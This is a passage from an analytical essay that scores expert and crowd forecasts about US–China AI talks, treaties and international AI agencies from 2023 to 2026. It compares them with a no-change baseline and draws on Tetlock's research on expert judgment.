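The Biden–Xi summit in November 2023 led to more specific expectations. Press reports beforehand had predicted a ban on some military uses of AI, and Trivium China's *From slogging to dialoguing* notes that the agreement to hold talks fell short of that. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), experts said an agreement could include a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear systems. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that, without common objectives, the dialogue could become a "ritual airing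 of grievances". China's official summary of an August 2024 meeting pointed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024).

Almost none of these people gave a probability. A researcher has to get probabilities from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website where users estimate the chances of events under written rules for settling each question. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), a Metaculus question, covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance of such a treaty before 2025.

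| Source and date | Wording in brief | Theory implied | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" | Institutionalism | No such agency | Too vague to score |
| Watson, June 2023 | The IAEA model for AI has already failed | Realism | No such agency | Too vague to score |
| Ho and colleagues, July 2023 | Monitoring across geopolitical divides is "highly difficult" | Realism | No such monitoring | Too vague to score |
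| Trager and colleagues, August 2023 | Military arms control will be "relatively slow"; civilian models look workable | Institutionalism | A US–China statement on nuclear weapons; no civilian certification | Too vague to score: no measure of speed |
| Bremmer and Suleyman, August 2023 | Companies will largely set AI's path "for the next few years" | None of the state-centred theories | Mostly so, though Washington forced two models off the market for 18 days | Right, medium |
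| Kissinger and Allison, October 2023 | Great powers do not forgo a technology that a rival could turn on them | Realism | Neither power has accepted a limit | Right so far, medium |
| Press reports, November 2023 | The summit will ban some military uses of AI | Arms control theory | The summit agreed only on talks | Wrong, high |
| Experts in Breaking Defense, November 2023 | A deal could include a pledge on nuclear systems | Arms control theory | Both presidents affirmed human control in November 2024 | Right, medium, because of "could" |
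| Brookings, before the Geneva talks | Without common aims, a "ritual airing of grievances" | Institutionalism | Each side complained about the other in Geneva | Right, low |
| Chinese government, August 2024 | A second round of AI talks | Institutionalism | None before Biden left office | Wrong, medium, because it set no date |
| Csernatoni, October 2024 | Prospects of stronger regulation in Paris look "even dimmer" | Domestic-politics theory | Paris produced no binding rules | Right, high, but the agenda was already public |
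| Metaculus, October 2024 | 1% chance of a US–China treaty before 2025 | Realism | No treaty | Score 0.0001, high |

The verdict on the Brookings forecast deserves low confidence because observers disagree about what the Geneva talks achieved. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that the talks made no meaningful progress because the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted looser chip controls. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) also lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants, so the delegations may have differed less than Carnegie suggests. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the talks with the nuclear statement later in 2024.

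Converting verbal forecasts into probabilities is also risky. The Chinese summary scores 0.64 if a researcher reads it as an 80% forecast of a second round under Biden, but 0.36 if the researcher reads it as a 60% forecast. Both readings are defensible, so it is better to score verbal forecasts only as right or wrong.

### Which way the errors lean

Both of the forecasts that were clearly wrong overestimated how much American and Chinese diplomacy would achieve and how soon. But two errors are too few to show a pattern, and the sceptics avoided clear errors partly because they gave no dates.

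People may also have ruled out talks too firmly. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) write in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* that the November 2023 summit exceeded modest expectations, including on AI. Nover (2024) notes in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that the nuclear statement a year later followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. Chinese scholars in CSIS's *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么* (roughly, "What a China–US AI dialogue could discuss") had expected more from topics such as crime and terrorism than from defence, but the only commitment both governments put in writing before Biden left office was about nuclear weapons.

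Expectations of new institutions look more clearly too high, though the main questions are still open. In Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023), 69 forecasters gave a median 50% chance of such an agency before 2030. In earlier regimes, the median wait for a binding limit was 12 years, which would imply a chance of about 30% between the question's opening in October 2023 and 2030. The crowd will score 0.25 either way, while the historical estimate will score 0.09 if no agency appears and 0.49 if one does (lower is better).

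Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force*, a small play-money market, stood at 64% in December 2025 for a body modelled on the IAEA by the end of May 2027. That was a higher probability than Metaculus gave, even though the Manifold market allowed two and a half years less. The market does not require American or Chinese membership and resolves based on news reports, so its traders may have expected a much weaker body. If China's World AI Cooperation Organization comes into force by the deadline, traders could disagree about whether it counts.

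Small changes in wording matter on Metaculus too. Its forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States and China would be party to an AI treaty before 2030. They gave 35% on *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which asks whether the two countries will have signed one. The gap makes sense because ratification can take years, but a researcher who quotes only one figure could make the forecasters seem optimistic or pessimistic.

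A forecast with a fixed deadline can fall simply because less time remains. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) records that in September 2025 forecasters put a 46.4% chance on a new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members before 2029. By July 2026, Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* showed 35%. If the chance per month had stayed constant, ten months without such an organisation would have lowered the forecast to about 37%, so the passage of time may explain most of the drop.

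### Predicting no change

Any forecaster should at least beat a rule that gives every new development a probability of zero. The next table applies the rule to four settled questions. The earliest, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment* (2022), predates the period but shows what people expected before ChatGPT. Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?* asked about a treaty on the condition that Washington banned TikTok or forced its sale. The question about a Chinese frontier laboratory comes from two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*

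| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Forecasters' score | No-change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on new technologies, first half of 2022 | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 0 |
| US–China AI treaty before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 0 |
| US–China AI treaty, given a TikTok ban or sale | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Frontier AI laboratory in China before 2026 | 83% | Yes | 0.03 | 1 |

The rule beats the forecasters on the three questions about cooperation, but by too little to matter. It fails completely on the question about Chinese progress, which makes its average score worse than theirs, 0.25 against 0.007. Because that one question decides the comparison, the averages reflect the choice of questions more than anyone's skill.

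The rule also does well compared with the written statements. Seven remain after excluding the four vague ones and the conditional warning from Brookings. Five of the seven were right, and the rule would have been right in six cases. It would have avoided both diplomatic misses but been wrong where the nuclear statement was right.

How well the rule "nothing will change" works depends on the kind of event. Since 2023, it would have correctly forecast every year that governments would not accept binding limits on frontier models, but it would have missed the safety institutes, the Geneva talks, the UN panel and the incident channel that they set up.

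### Tetlock's experts and the "nearly right" defence

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports the best-known study of this kind. Over about two decades, 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics gave probabilities for tens of thousands of possible outcomes. On average they did little better than someone who rated every outcome equally likely, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. Experts who explained most things with one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than the "foxes", who drew on many. The experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate.

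Someone who explains chip controls, summits and UN votes all by relative gains is forecasting like one of Tetlock's hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. So is someone who sees an emerging regime in each of them. But Tetlock scored people rather than theories, and an overconfident realist can score badly with a sound theory by forecasting 99% where the theory supports only 70%.

Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their failures. Many said they had been nearly right, or right but early. The same defence could be made for the reports of a ban at the November 2023 summit, because Biden and Xi did agree on something similar a year later. The defence is sometimes fair, since a forecaster who misses by a month knows more than one who misses by a decade. Scorers can allow for it fairly by fixing a grace period in advance and giving it to everybody, including the sceptics. A 12-month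 grace period from the summit on 15 November 2023 would have ended one day before the nuclear statement of 16 November 2024, so the reports would still have been wrong. A longer grace period would not have made them right either, because the statement was narrower than the reported ban.

Experts seldom apply the defence to forecasts they got right. Someone who correctly predicted in 2023 that the summit would produce no ban was within a year of being partly wrong, but is unlikely to point this out.

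Another bias is that people remember striking forecasts better than dull ones. They still quote OpenAI's call for an IAEA for AI, but few remember anyone who said in 2023 that governments would hold meetings and sign little. The table has this bias too, since several of its 12 statements come from famous people or prominent magazines. The statements are also not fully independent, because Trager helped write both academic proposals and Suleyman and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind.

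A better sample would follow a rule set in advance, such as including every article on AI diplomacy in five named journals between July 2023 and December 2024, or every Metaculus question on the subject. It should keep dull and cancelled forecasts. Metaculus annulled a 5% forecast of a US–China treaty because it applied only if TikTok was neither banned nor sold. Researchers should not score that forecast, but they should still record it, because "my conditions were never met" is another excuse on Tetlock's list, and they need the original wording to check whether the forecaster stated any conditions.
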